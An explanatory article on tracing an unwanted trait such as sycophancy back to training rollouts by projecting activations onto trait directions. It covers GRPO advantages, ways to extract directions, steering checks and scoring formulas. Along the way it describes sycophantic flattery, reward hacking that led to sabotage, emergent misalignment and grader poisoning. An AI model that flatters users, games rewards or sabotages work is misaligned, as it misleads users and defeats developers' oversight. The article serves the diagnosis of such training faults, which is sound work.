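# Screening Training Rollouts with Activation Directions Linked to an Unwanted Trait

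## Rollouts, training environments and the question of which one taught a trait

Developers use reinforcement learning to improve a language model after its initial training. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and each update makes high-scoring behavior more likely. This process sometimes gives the model an unwanted trait, such as sycophancy, which is a tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Screening by trait direction is one way to look for the training material responsible. Researchers find a direction in the model's activations that represents the trait, then rank the material by how strongly it pushes the model along that direction.

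Suppose a developer trains a model on forty sources of tasks, including mathematics, programming, customer support and feedback on users' writing. The finished model is more sycophantic than the one the developer started with. It praises weak drafts and drops correct answers when a user objects. In the writing source, a second language model grades the feedback and gives higher marks to feedback that pleases the writer. This could be due to an oversight in the grading instructions or to poisoning, where someone tampers with a grader so that it rewards a behavior of their choosing. The developer doesn't know about the grader's bias, and has only the sycophantic model and a very large log of its attempts at the tasks.

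*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two habits in this example as sycophantic praise and sycophantic agreement. It measures agreement as the share of factual questions on which a model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one when the user pushes back.

A milder case occurred in production. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The cause was a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward was higher for answers with creature words than for answers to the same problem without them. OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet creature words rose by nearly the same proportion in samples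 without those instructions. This trait was easier to investigate than sycophancy because a script can count the word "goblin", whereas sycophancy has no such marker.

### What GRPO does with a group of rollouts

An *environment* is a source of training tasks and the rule for rewarding attempts at them. A *rollout* is one complete response or episode that a model generates during reinforcement learning, along with its reward.

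Large training mixtures contain many environments, many of them faulty. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 147 environments and merged 305 fixes into 114 environment repositories during the run. Many of the fixes addressed crashes and lost sessions, but others corrected graders that rewarded the wrong thing. In 16 environments, a constant answer earned much of the score. On one graphics-programming task, rejecting every input accounted for about 80% of each of the top three scores, which were roughly double the best honest score. None of the reported faults involved flattery, but they make it plausible that one grader in forty rewards something its author never intended.

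Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for turning rewards into updates. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the model generates a group of rollouts for the same prompt, and the algorithm compares their rewards. It subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward and, in the standard version, divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the rollout's *advantage*, which is the same for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the rollout.

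In one example prompt, a user shares a dull short story and asks whether it is ready for a publisher. The model generates four rollouts, and the flawed grader scores them out of ten. The scores average 6, with a standard deviation of about 1.87.

| Rollout | Reward | Advantage | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the story brilliant and ready to send | 9 | +1.60 | More likely |
| Praises the story, then mentions two faults | 6 | 0 | None |
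| Lists the faults plainly | 5 | −0.53 | Less likely |
| Explains that the story needs rewriting | 4 | −1.07 | Less likely |

A developer cannot tell from the text of a rollout alone what it taught the model, because the sign of the advantage determines whether training makes the reply more or less likely. If an honest grader had given the flattering reply the lowest mark of the four, GRPO would have made that reply less likely and trained the model away from flattery. If the grader had given all four replies equal marks, every advantage would have been zero and the group would have taught the model nothing, apart from the effect of any penalty term the developer adds.

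### Activations, directions and projection

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. These are distinct from its parameters, the stored numbers that training changes. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. For each token, a transformer maintains a running vector called the *residual stream*. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. After the last layer, the model uses the vector to predict the next token.

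A vector with several thousand entries is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and some directions in that space correspond to concepts people recognize. Lambert traces the idea to Word2vec, an early system for representing words as vectors, in which subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen". Character traits seem to have directions too. Researchers usually find a trait's direction by contrasting the model's activations on responses that show the trait with its activations on responses that do not.

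*Projection* then reduces an activation vector to a single number by taking its dot product with a unit-length trait direction. In two dimensions, an activation of (3, 1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8) give 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. To get one number for a whole response, researchers can average the residual stream over the response's tokens at a chosen layer and project the average. A high projection on a sycophancy direction means that the model's activations as it processes the text resemble those that accompany sycophantic responses. It does not show whether training on that text would make the model more sycophantic.

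### What it means for data to have taught a trait

Attributing sycophancy to the writing environment means claiming that the model would have been less sycophantic if the developer had trained it without that environment. *GUDA* (2026), a paper on diffusion models (the kind behind many image generators), similarly defines the influence of any group of training data as the difference between the model trained on all the data and a model trained without that group.

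The definition leaves some choices open. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that one has to specify the behavior to measure, the change to make to the data, and the training process that follows the change. In their experiments on a small image classifier, varying any one of these could change how the examples ranked by influence, even when every influence was computed exactly. The same issue arises with environments. Zarov and colleagues used a curriculum that favored environments whose rewards were changing fastest, so deleting one environment from their mixture would have shifted its share of the training to the others. A developer could instead keep the environment and repair its grader, and the sycophancy that remained could then be different.

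Reinforcement learning adds a complication because the model generates its own training data. Removing one rollout changes the next update, and the slightly different model then produces different rollouts, which alter later updates. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore define the influence of a training sample as the change in the final result from removing the sample and replaying all later training with newly generated rollouts. In a simulated moon landing, they found samples that looked harmful over a short stretch of training but helped over a longer one.

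The change in later rollouts may be the smaller part of the effect. On two simulated-robot tasks, an estimate that ignored this change correlated with actual retraining about as well as the full estimate did, near 0.2 for both. But the comparison covered only two consecutive rounds of training, so it is weak evidence about a long run on a language model.

### Why retraining is the standard, and why developers ration it

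The direct way to check an attribution is the *retraining test*, which follows the definition by removing or altering the suspect data, training again and measuring the trait. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, ran this test on GRPO, using a behavior whose cause was known. After a short supervised warm-up that introduced an association between a trigger word and a nonsense word, a small model received bonus rewards for producing the nonsense word in response to the trigger. Retraining without the rollouts that received the bonus cut the share of test prompts that drew out the nonsense word by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points across three random seeds. Retraining without an equal number of randomly chosen rollouts did not change that share on any seed, which rules out the smaller amount of data as the explanation for the drop.

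Retraining a model with parts of its data left out takes too many runs. In *LoRIF* (2026), checking the effect of removing 50 individual examples from the training data of GPT2-small, a tiny model by current standards, took 2,550 training runs: one full run and 50 reduced ones for each of 50 seeds. Removing whole environments instead of single examples reduces the number of runs, but not enough. For a mixture of 147 environments like that of Zarov and colleagues, leaving out each one in turn on three seeds would take 441 reduced runs plus three full ones, on a 120-billion-parameter model with episodes that lasted up to five hours.

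The retraining test also needs repeated seeds. In Nautiyal's main experiment, three runs with identical settings ended with the planted behavior on 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts, so a developer could easily draw the wrong conclusion from a single reduced run. And if two environments both reward flattery, leaving out either one may barely change the model, because the other still teaches it. In practice, a developer can run the retraining test only on a short list of suspected environments, and needs a method that takes less compute to draw up that list.

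One easy way is to have an LLM judge, a language model that reads text and scores it for a trait, go through the log and flag environments where flattering rollouts earned high rewards. This would probably work in the writing example, but it is less promising when the data that teach a trait do not look like the trait. Blank and colleagues describe a preference-training stage that raised a model's rate of sycophantic agreement from 12% to 32%, although they found no overt example of it in the data.

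A more dramatic case is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on narrow flawed data produces broadly harmful behavior. Known triggers include insecure code and bad medical advice. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice, then asked it 44 questions on subjects that included its view of the world. A judge rated about 45% of the answers misaligned, though such answers were very rare before fine-tuning. Harmless versions of datasets like these do not have a comparable effect.

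Reinforcement learning can also cause this. Zarov and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues that models which learned reward hacks (ways of getting the reward without doing the task) in coding environments later showed broader misalignment, including sabotage. A judge checking those coding rollouts for malice might find only bad code.

Narrow training may strengthen a harmful persona the model already represents internally, an explanation Paulo and colleagues discuss. If so, the model's activations could show a connection that isn't visible in the text.

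### Two shortcuts

To use direction scores, the developer runs each rollout through the model, records the activations and projects them onto the trait direction, then compares the scores across rollouts or averages them by environment. The method assumes that training toward responses that score high on the direction moves the model along it. A refinement compares each training response with what the model would have written without the training, since training on a response the model would have given anyway changes it little. The method needs no retraining or gradients, but its results depend on whether the direction represents the right trait.

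Gradient attribution uses gradients, which list how a small change in each of the model's parameters would affect some quantity, such as the probability of a given response. The developer computes one gradient for the rollout and another for the unwanted behavior. If the update from the rollout would also strengthen the behavior, the rollout counts as a likely cause. Influence functions, a more elaborate form, also correct for the curvature of the training loss. Gradient attribution is closer to the definition of attribution because it estimates what an update does to the model, but it takes much more computation. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) found that the simplest direction score was about twenty times faster than influence functions.

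Screening training data by trait direction goes back to Chen and colleagues' 2025 work on persona vectors. A persona vector is a trait direction for an aspect of a model's character, and their example traits were "evil", sycophancy and hallucination (fabricating facts). Kowal and colleagues credit Chen and colleagues with showing that these vectors can identify fine-tuning data that will bring out a given persona. According to Lambert, the screening also catches problem samples that content filters based on language models miss.

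Researchers were still using the technique in late 2026. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compared two ways of implanting the same seven false facts by projecting both training corpora onto eight persona directions. Only sycophancy separated the corpora on every fact, but the researchers considered it the hardest trait to read as a clean sign of the misalignment under study. The difference on "evil" was reversed for three facts.

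Chen and colleagues' result concerned fine-tuning data, and rollouts need to be scored differently. Ordinary fine-tuning makes every example in the dataset more likely, whereas GRPO makes rollouts with positive advantage more likely and those with negative advantage less likely. A rollout's projection therefore means little without the sign of its advantage.

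## Finding a direction in a model's activations for the trait

Before scoring rollouts, the developer needs a direction to score them against. The main methods find one by contrasting activations from different system prompts, from different single-token answers, or from the model before and after training. The contrasted activations should differ in the trait and in as little else as possible, since any other difference also becomes part of the direction. Other methods train a classifier or search a dictionary of ready-made directions.

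### Contrastive system prompts

To find a persona vector, the developer starts with a written description of the trait and uses it to write pairs of system prompts, which are instructions a model receives before the user's message. The developer writes one prompt in each pair to elicit the trait and the other to elicit its opposite. The developer also writes questions whose answers could show the trait, such as a request for an opinion on a weak business plan.

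Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the remaining steps. They combined 20 questions with five phrasings of the instruction, which gave 100 prompts per trait. The model responds under both the positive and the negative instructions. An LLM judge scores each response from 0 to 100, once for how well it shows the intended character and once for coherence, and the researchers keep only responses that score above 50 on both. They then average the residual stream over each response's tokens at one layer, average again over the responses, and subtract:

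v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

Dividing v by its own length gives the unit-length trait direction.

Both sides use the same questions, so the subject matter largely cancels in the subtraction. The filter matters because models don't always follow the instruction, and honest answers among the sycophantic ones would weaken the contrast. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, looked for a direction for altruism and kept a pair of responses only if the altruistic one scored at least 50 and its counterpart scored below 50.

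The direction contains everything that the two prompts change consistently. A model told to flatter may also write longer and more excited replies, and length and excitement then become part of the "sycophancy" direction.

The developer must also decide which tokens to take activations from. *Persona Matters* (2026) computed three versions of each vector, using the average over the prompt's tokens, the average over the response's tokens, and the last prompt token alone. The response average fits screening best, because screening also averages over the response tokens of each rollout.

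### Paired completions that differ in one token

A developer can get a tighter contrast from ready-made text. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) did this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* to find out which training stages and datasets had made three open models sycophantic. The models were SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, which all have public checkpoints from successive stages of training.

Each of their 450 items is a multiple-choice question. A fictional user gives a short biography that includes an opinion, then asks a question about that subject with two options, A and B. The sycophantic completion is the letter that matches the user's opinion. The researchers run the model on the prompt with each letter in turn and record the residual stream at the letter, the only position where the two texts differ. The direction at layer ℓ is the mean of the paired differences:

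v(ℓ) = (1/450) × Σ [a(ℓ, prompt, sycophantic letter) − a(ℓ, prompt, other letter)]

The letters A and B themselves produce different activations, so the researchers made A the sycophantic answer in exactly half of the items. Suppose sycophancy contributes s to each difference, and writing A instead of B contributes t. The difference is s + t when the sycophantic answer is A and s − t when it is B. Over a balanced set, the t terms cancel and the average is s.

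This method needs no generated text and no judge, and two passes per item give a direction at every layer. However, it covers little of the trait. The items concern politics, philosophy and research on language processing, and sycophancy in them means choosing a letter. None involves praising a bad short story, so a developer who suspects the writing environment would be relying on one direction to cover both kinds of sycophancy. That may not work, because *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) cites work by Vennemeyer and colleagues that separates sycophantic agreement from sycophantic praise in the activations.

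### Responses from before and after training

A developer may know that training changed the model but be unable to describe the change well. They can then collect responses to the same prompts from before and after training, and use the difference in activations between the two sets of responses as the direction.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, applied this to OLMo 2 7B. The study compared the model before and after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of accepted and rejected responses. After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, but only if the request came with a formatting instruction such as a word limit.

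To isolate this behavior, the researchers had another model write 8,000 harmful requests. They sampled 100 responses to each from both checkpoints, with and without a formatting instruction. They kept the 150 requests that drew harmful text only from the later checkpoint and only with the formatting instruction. For each of these requests, they ran both checkpoints' responses through the earlier checkpoint, averaged the activations over each response, and subtracted one checkpoint's average from the other's. The direction is the average of the 150 differences.

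Because the same checkpoint processes both responses, the difference in activations reflects what the responses contain. Rosser and Lee (2026), in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, instead ran the same behavior-eliciting queries through the model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the shift in activations. This shift also includes any general changes in how the model represents text, even those that don't affect the behavior.

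The subtraction doesn't require naming the trait, but researchers can choose prompts that target it. Xiao and Aranguri used toxicity scores to select their 150 requests. Without such filtering, the average would combine all the changes from training. When they compared the checkpoints on a random sample of user prompts, they found clusters for compliance with harmful requests, but also for formatting changes and wordier greetings. If the sycophantic model in the running example has also learned to write longer replies, a direction computed from unfiltered prompts would partly measure length.

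The method also requires a trained model that already shows the behavior, so it suits investigation after the fact better than monitoring from the first update.

### Probes and sparse-autoencoder features

A probe is a small classifier that reads activations. Rosser and Lee trained one for each of several behaviors, including heavy validation of users' feelings. They had a 32-billion-parameter model write responses that should score +5 or −5 on a rubric for the behavior, then recorded the activations and fitted a logistic regression. This computes

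P(high-trait response) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the response's mean activation, and fitting adjusts the weights w and the constant b to separate the two groups. The vector w, divided by its length, is the trait direction.

A difference of means depends only on the two groups' averages. Logistic regression also accounts for the spread within each group, so it can weight a small but reliable difference more heavily than a large but noisy one. Logistic regression often gives a better classifier, but an activation pattern that predicts a trait may have little to do with how the model produces that trait.

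*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), by Genadi and colleagues, used probe directions to steer several parts of a model. According to Aamir and Bin Adil's summary, probes could detect sycophancy in the residual stream, but directions from there steered the model poorly. Steering worked only through a small set of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens.

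Directions can also come from a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions "features" and label each one by reading the texts that activate it most.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched such dictionaries for features behind emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned copies of four models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and other copies on good advice from the same fields. They ran both sets on 44 prompts, averaged each feature's activation, and ranked the features by how much higher that average was in the copies trained on harmful advice. Comparing copies trained in the same field removes features that become more active after any training in that field.

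Most of the 200 features with the largest increases concerned things like conversation structure or particular tokens, so the researchers read the labels and chose about 30 candidates per model. They then added each candidate to an aligned model's activations. Only 20% of the candidates produced misalignment, and the size of a feature's increase did not predict its effect.

Selecting by label still helped, since features drawn at random from the same top 200 almost never produced coherent misaligned answers. The strongest feature was in Gemma 3 27B and normally activates on attempts to persuade a model to enter an "uncensored" or "evil" mode. Adding it produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning.

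A sparse autoencoder feature comes with a label that a developer can read and question. But this method requires an autoencoder for the right model and layer, and the trait may not correspond to any single feature.

### Steering and the choice of layer

Subtracting one group's mean activations from another's always gives a vector, even when the two groups differ only by chance. Aamir and Bin Adil looked for a direction that predicts whether a small model will abandon a correct answer when a user objects. They read the activations just before the model's second reply.

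A direction built from 52 episodes, using activations with 1,536 dimensions, had an AUROC of 0.81. This means that 81% of the time, a randomly chosen episode in which the model gave in scored higher than one in which it held firm, compared with 50% by chance. On questions left out when building the direction, the AUROC fell to 0.53. Larger samples reached only 0.58 in this model and 0.55 in another. The same procedure perfectly identified whether a prompt contained an objection, so it could find a direction when one was there.

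The result doesn't rule out usable sycophancy directions elsewhere, because both models had under two billion parameters and a trait may be easier to read from the reply itself than from the moment before it. But it does show why a developer should test a direction on fresh examples.

The *steering check* tests a direction's effect on behavior. The developer adds the direction to the model's activations as it generates text, and sees whether the trait rises. Subtracting the direction should make the trait fall. Yang and colleagues used this formula:

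a ← a + α × σ × v̂

Here a is the residual stream at one layer, v̂ is the unit-length direction, and α sets the strength, from −3 to +3. σ is the standard deviation of the contrast activations' projections onto v̂, and scaling by it makes a given α comparable across layers and models. In the earlier example, an activation of (3, 1) had a projection of 2.6 on the direction (0.6, 0.8). If σ is 0.5 and α is 3, steering adds 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.9, 1.2). The activation becomes (3.9, 2.2), and its projection rises by 1.5 to 4.1.

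The check can also help to choose the layer. Xiao and Aranguri steered at layers 16 to 26 and kept layer 20, one of the two most effective. Other researchers choose the layer by convention. *Persona Matters* used a layer about halfway through each model for every trait, and Sun and Zhang used layer 20 of 28.

Yang and colleagues tested steering at every layer on 300 new multiple-choice items. At each layer, they measured how far positive steering could raise the log-odds of the sycophantic answer and how far negative steering could lower them. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of that answer's probability to the other answer's. They chose the layer where the sum of the two changes was largest. They ignored any setting that cut the combined probability of the two answer options, A and B, to less than half its usual value, because the model was then no longer reliably giving valid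 answers.

They then steered the models on 20 open-ended prompts in which the user sought agreement with a dubious opinion, praise for weak work, confirmation of a false belief or approval of a bad plan. An LLM judge scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 100. The table shows the change from the unsteered score, which was between 21 and 28.

| Model | Selected layer | α = −3 | α = +3 | α = +3 at layer 15 | Random direction at layer 15 |
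|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 15 | −6.2 | +26.5 | +26.5 | +4.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 12 | −5.2 | +20.2 | +27.0 | +1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 13 | −11.0 | +0.8 | +7.2 | −3.6 |

In SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, positive steering roughly doubled the score, with little loss of coherence. Steering with random directions of the same size had far less effect, so the rise was not a general effect of disturbing the model.

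In OLMo 3, the rise of 0.8 had a standard error of 3.4, so positive steering had no detectable effect. Negative steering did reduce sycophancy, which suggests that the direction was relevant but the layer was a poor choice. The multiple-choice test was a poor guide for selecting the layer because strong positive steering made the models answer "Agree" more often, even on the 100 items where the sycophantic answer was to disagree. Balancing the letters could not prevent this, because it cancels a preference for A or B but not for the word "Agree". At OLMo 3's selected layer, positive steering lowered the multiple-choice measure at every strength, and the layer ranked first only because of its response to negative steering.

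The researchers compared every third layer using the open-ended prompts, and layer 15 gave the largest rise in all three models. For OLMo 3, the rise was 7.2 points. Part of that rise could be luck, because it was the largest from ten layers tested on the same 20 prompts.

The choice of layer can matter a great deal. In SmolLM3, positive steering raised sycophancy by 26.5 points at layer 15 but did not raise it at layer 12. A developer would do better to choose the layer using text similar to the rollouts, then confirm the choice on separate prompts.

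Passing the check does not show that the direction is specific to sycophancy. In all 20 open-ended prompts, agreeing with the user was the sycophantic response, so a direction for agreement in general would have passed too. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found this problem in practice. Sycophantic agreement and agreement with true statements could be separated in the activations, but steering with a direction computed from both together did not seem to affect one more than the other.

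Adding prompts where the user is right would help, since steering along a true sycophancy direction should leave those answers mostly unchanged. Xiao and Aranguri made a similar comparison. Their direction raised harmful compliance when the request included a formatting instruction and had almost no effect otherwise, which matches the behavior they were trying to explain.

### What agreement between two directions shows

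Another common check is to build the direction twice from different material and compare the results. The usual measure is *cosine similarity*, the dot product of the two unit-length vectors. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are almost perpendicular. Yang and colleagues drew random directions, and all of them had cosine similarities within 0.03 of zero with their sycophancy direction.

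They computed a second sycophancy direction from 300 items in another collection, none of which were among the original 450. Its cosine with the original direction was between 0.89 and 0.96 on every checkpoint they tested, which shows that the direction does not depend on those particular 450 items. These cosines are about as high as one would expect between samples of a single dataset. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared directions from smaller samples of 36 datasets with a 500-example reference for each, and most cosines exceeded 0.9 with 100 examples and 0.95 with 150.

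The agreement does not show that the direction represents sycophancy. Both collections use biographies, opinions and lettered options, so this shared format could contribute to both directions and raise the cosine. High agreement also does not guarantee an effect on behavior. For the final OLMo 3 model, the cosine was 0.91 at the layer where positive steering had no detectable effect. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports a similar case in Qwen-3.5 9B, where vectors from different datasets had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 but steering did not change the behavior.

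Vectors that point in quite different directions can also induce the same trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues built three vectors for "evil" from character descriptions, dialogues and stories. The cosine between any two was below 0.5, so they were more than 60 degrees apart. Each raised the judge's evil score, by an average of 10 to 13 points depending on the format. The vectors brought out different forms of the trait. For instance, sadism was rare under the dialogue vector. Replacing the LLM judge that filtered the responses changed the vectors much less, with cosines of at least 0.93 between vectors for the same trait.

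The developer with forty environments would get a more useful test from two directions built from different formats, such as opinion questions and feedback on drafts, than from two built from the same format. If both directions rank the writing environment near the top, the result is less likely to be an artifact of either format.

### When directions form, and using them at another checkpoint

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also traced when these directions appear by extracting them at 17 points during OLMo 3 7B's pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Models at this stage do not follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character named Alex who had a given trait, such as being desperate to please, and had the model continue a sentence about him.

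Usable persona vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, after about 13 billion of some 6 trillion tokens. They may form even earlier, since the method cannot work until the model writes coherent text. Timing varied by trait, with the vector for "evil" appearing early and the one for humor barely emerging by the end. Random vectors and vectors built from the same responses with shuffled labels had little effect or slightly reduced the trait.

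The directions then kept changing, mostly early on. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, and the similarity rose steadily over time. Vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished OLMo 3 model, even after it had gone through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The researchers conclude that these later stages change how strongly the model expresses a persona but don't create or erase its direction. The main findings held for a second model, Apertus 8B, although its earlier "evil" vectors had almost no effect on the finished version.

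A developer can therefore probably extract a sycophancy direction for screening from the starting checkpoint, before reinforcement learning begins. The exception is a direction built from responses before and after training.

Reinforcement learning may still rotate a direction. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) measured a direction that separates reasoning from memorization, once before GRPO and once after. The cosine similarity between the two versions averaged 0.45 across layers. It was high in the earliest layers and fell to 0.17 around layer 15, in the middle of the network, where researchers often read traits. A sycophancy direction may rotate by a different amount, so a developer should measure the rotation in their own model.

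A rotated direction can pass the steering check and still give poor scores. Steering needs only a large enough push with some component along the right direction, which may be why vectors with a cosine of 0.3 still worked, but scoring depends on small differences between rollouts. If the old direction has a cosine of 0.45 with the current one, a rollout that moves one unit along the current direction scores only 0.45 higher on the old one. Most of the old direction measures something else, so two equally sycophantic rollouts could get quite different scores.

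The best layer and the scale of the activations can also change between checkpoints. Yang and colleagues' rule selected layer 18 for the base version of SmolLM3 and layer 15 for the final version. Moskvoretskii and colleagues expressed steering strength as a fraction of the average activation length because that length varied so much between checkpoints. They still had to retune the strength for finished models, raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 for sycophancy in Apertus. Raw projections from two checkpoints are therefore not directly comparable.

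During a GRPO run, the model generating the rollouts changes with every update. The simplest way to keep the rollouts' scores comparable is to extract the direction from one checkpoint and run every rollout through that checkpoint. Xiao and Aranguri used the checkpoint from before training. Yang and colleagues scored training data with the final checkpoint, and reached the same conclusions when they repeated the work with the base checkpoint. A developer who prefers to score each rollout with the checkpoint that generated it should re-extract the direction at intervals and repeat the steering check each time.

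## Scoring a single rollout against the direction

The main scores all compare a rollout's average activation at the direction's layer, *a*, with the unit-length trait direction, v̂. One score uses *a* unchanged. The others first subtract the average activation for the training examples, for the model's own reply to the same prompt, or for a rejected reply to that prompt.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) interpret a projection as an estimate of the log-odds that a text expresses a concept. This score describes the text itself, but subtracting a suitable baseline brings it closer to what a model would learn from training on the text.

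### Four scores

The *vector filter* is the projection alone:

vector filter = a · v̂

Scoring a rollout takes one forward pass, in which the model processes the existing text without generating any more. Kowal and colleagues scored 1,000 examples this way in 57 seconds. They note that the vector filter also gives high scores to responses the model would have written anyway. If a user asks for a birthday message, almost any reply will be warm and complimentary, and it may score high on a sycophancy direction for that reason alone.

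The *centered projection*, which Yang and colleagues used, subtracts the mean activation of the training data, μ:

centered projection = (a − μ) · v̂

After centering, an average training example scores zero, so a positive score means the example lies further along the direction than average. Centering needs no extra forward passes, because μ is an average of activations the developer already has. It also leaves the ranking unchanged, since every score shifts by the same amount.

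Subtracting the same mean from chat-formatted and plain text cannot remove a constant offset between them, although Yang and colleagues write that centering does so. A variant in their appendix can remove the offset because it shifts each format's scores by a different constant, using 1,200 everyday chats and 1,200 web documents as neutral references. A developer comparing chat environments with coding environments could have a similar offset in their scores.

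The *projection difference* uses a separate baseline for each prompt. Kowal and colleagues restate the formula from Chen and colleagues' work on persona vectors:

projection difference = [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)] · v̂

Here x is the prompt, y is the training response and y′ is the model's own response to x. In the birthday example, both responses are warm, so most of the warmth cancels.

To compute this score, the model must generate y′ and then process it in a second forward pass. Generation is slow because the model produces one token at a time, whereas a forward pass processes all the tokens of an existing text at once. Kowal and colleagues needed 142 seconds for their 1,000 examples and attribute most of the slowdown to generation. In an environment where episodes last hours, each baseline would take about as long as another episode. A single baseline is also a random sample. If the model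 flatters the user in half of its replies, the score depends on whether the baseline happens to be one of them. Averaging several baselines reduces this noise but requires generating more replies.

GRPO provides a baseline that takes less compute, because it already samples several rollouts for each prompt. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) subtract the group's average projection from each rollout's projection, then divide the result by the group's standard deviation or 0.1, whichever is larger. The 0.1 minimum keeps tiny differences within a group from becoming extreme scores.

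The fourth score applies to preference data, where each prompt comes with a chosen and a rejected response. In their Goodfire study, Xiao and Aranguri took the difference between the two activations and computed its cosine with the direction:

d = a(x, chosen) − a(x, rejected)

pair cosine = (d · v̂) / ‖d‖

‖d‖ is the length of d. Scoring each pair takes two forward passes and no generation, since the dataset already contains both responses. Scoring all 378,000 pairs in OLMo 2's preference data took about 12 hours on an H100, a data-center GPU.

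The pairs' scores ranged from −0.63 to 0.59. In the five highest-scoring pairs, the chosen response complied with an explicit or demeaning request and the rejected response refused. In the five lowest, the chosen response refused and the rejected one complied. The sign of the score therefore matched the direction preference training would push the model, which projecting the chosen response alone would not guarantee.

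Blank and colleagues applied the same score to sycophantic agreement. In their formula for the direction, each checkpoint processes its own responses, so the direction could include general shifts between the checkpoints. The pairs cannot contain such a shift because the earlier checkpoint processes all of them.

### A worked example

Suppose the trait direction is (0.6, 0.8) and a rollout's average activation is (2, 1). The model's own baseline response to the prompt has activation (1, 1), and the mean activation over the data is (1, 0.5). The pair cosine in the table uses the rollout as the chosen response and the baseline as the rejected one.

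| Score | Calculation | Result | Forward passes | Extra generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 | 2.0 | 1 | None |
| Centered projection | (2 − 1) × 0.6 + (1 − 0.5) × 0.8 | 1.0 | 1 | None |
| Projection difference | (2 − 1) × 0.6 + (1 − 1) × 0.8 | 0.6 | 2 | 1 response |
| Pair cosine | 0.6 / length of (1, 0) | 0.6 | 2 | None |

The rollout has a projection of 2.0, but the baseline response already has a projection of 1.4, so only 0.6 is specific to this rollout. The pair cosine is also 0.6, but only because the difference between the two activations, (1, 0), has a length of 1.

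The cosine puts every example's score between −1 and 1, but it ignores the size of the activation. The activation (2, 1) has a projection of 2.0 and a length of about 2.24, so its cosine with the direction is 0.89. A second example with the much smaller activation (0.2, 0.25) has a projection of only 0.32, but its length is also about 0.32, so its cosine is almost exactly 1. The cosine would rank the second example first, although its projection is less than a sixth as large. Yang and colleagues avoided the cosine because, they noted, it would favor short examples with small activations whatever their content.

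The pair cosine has the same weakness when two responses are nearly identical. If their activations differ by (0.06, 0.08), the pair gets the maximum cosine of 1 even though the projections differ by only 0.1. For preference pairs, Yang and colleagues subtracted the rejected response's projection from the chosen one's without dividing by vector length, which preserves the size of the difference. But this can favor pairs whose responses differ greatly in many ways, such as word count and format, and also differ along the direction. Near-identical pairs do not seem to have dominated the top of Xiao and Aranguri's ranking, where the responses differed as clearly as compliance differs from refusal.

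### Which tokens to include

Yang and colleagues scored only the assistant's turns in chat data. GRPO trains the model only on tokens the model generated, so the developer should also leave user messages and, for agents, tool output out of the score. The prompt still affects the score, because the activation at each response token depends on all the text before it. This is one reason to subtract a baseline for the same prompt.

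Whether a score works can depend on which token the activations are read from. Wu and Tang write that they read activations at the last token of the prompt. Every rollout in a GRPO group has the same prompt, and in these models later text cannot affect the activations at earlier tokens, so the method as described would give every rollout in a group the same score. They report scores that clearly separate rollouts that cheat from those that don't, so they presumably read activations from the rollouts themselves.

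The developer can average the activations across tokens and project the result onto the direction, or project each token's activation and then average. Both give the same score because projection is linear. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) projects each token first, which also produces a heatmap of the score across the text. Saving the token scores lets a developer see which passage raised the average and try other ways of combining the scores without running the model again.

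Yang and colleagues found that answers of one or two tokens received extreme scores. The peculiarities of individual tokens tend to average out over a long response, but not over so few tokens. Environments with multiple-choice questions could therefore fill both ends of a ranking with rollouts unrelated to the trait. Setting a minimum length or ranking short answers separately would prevent this.

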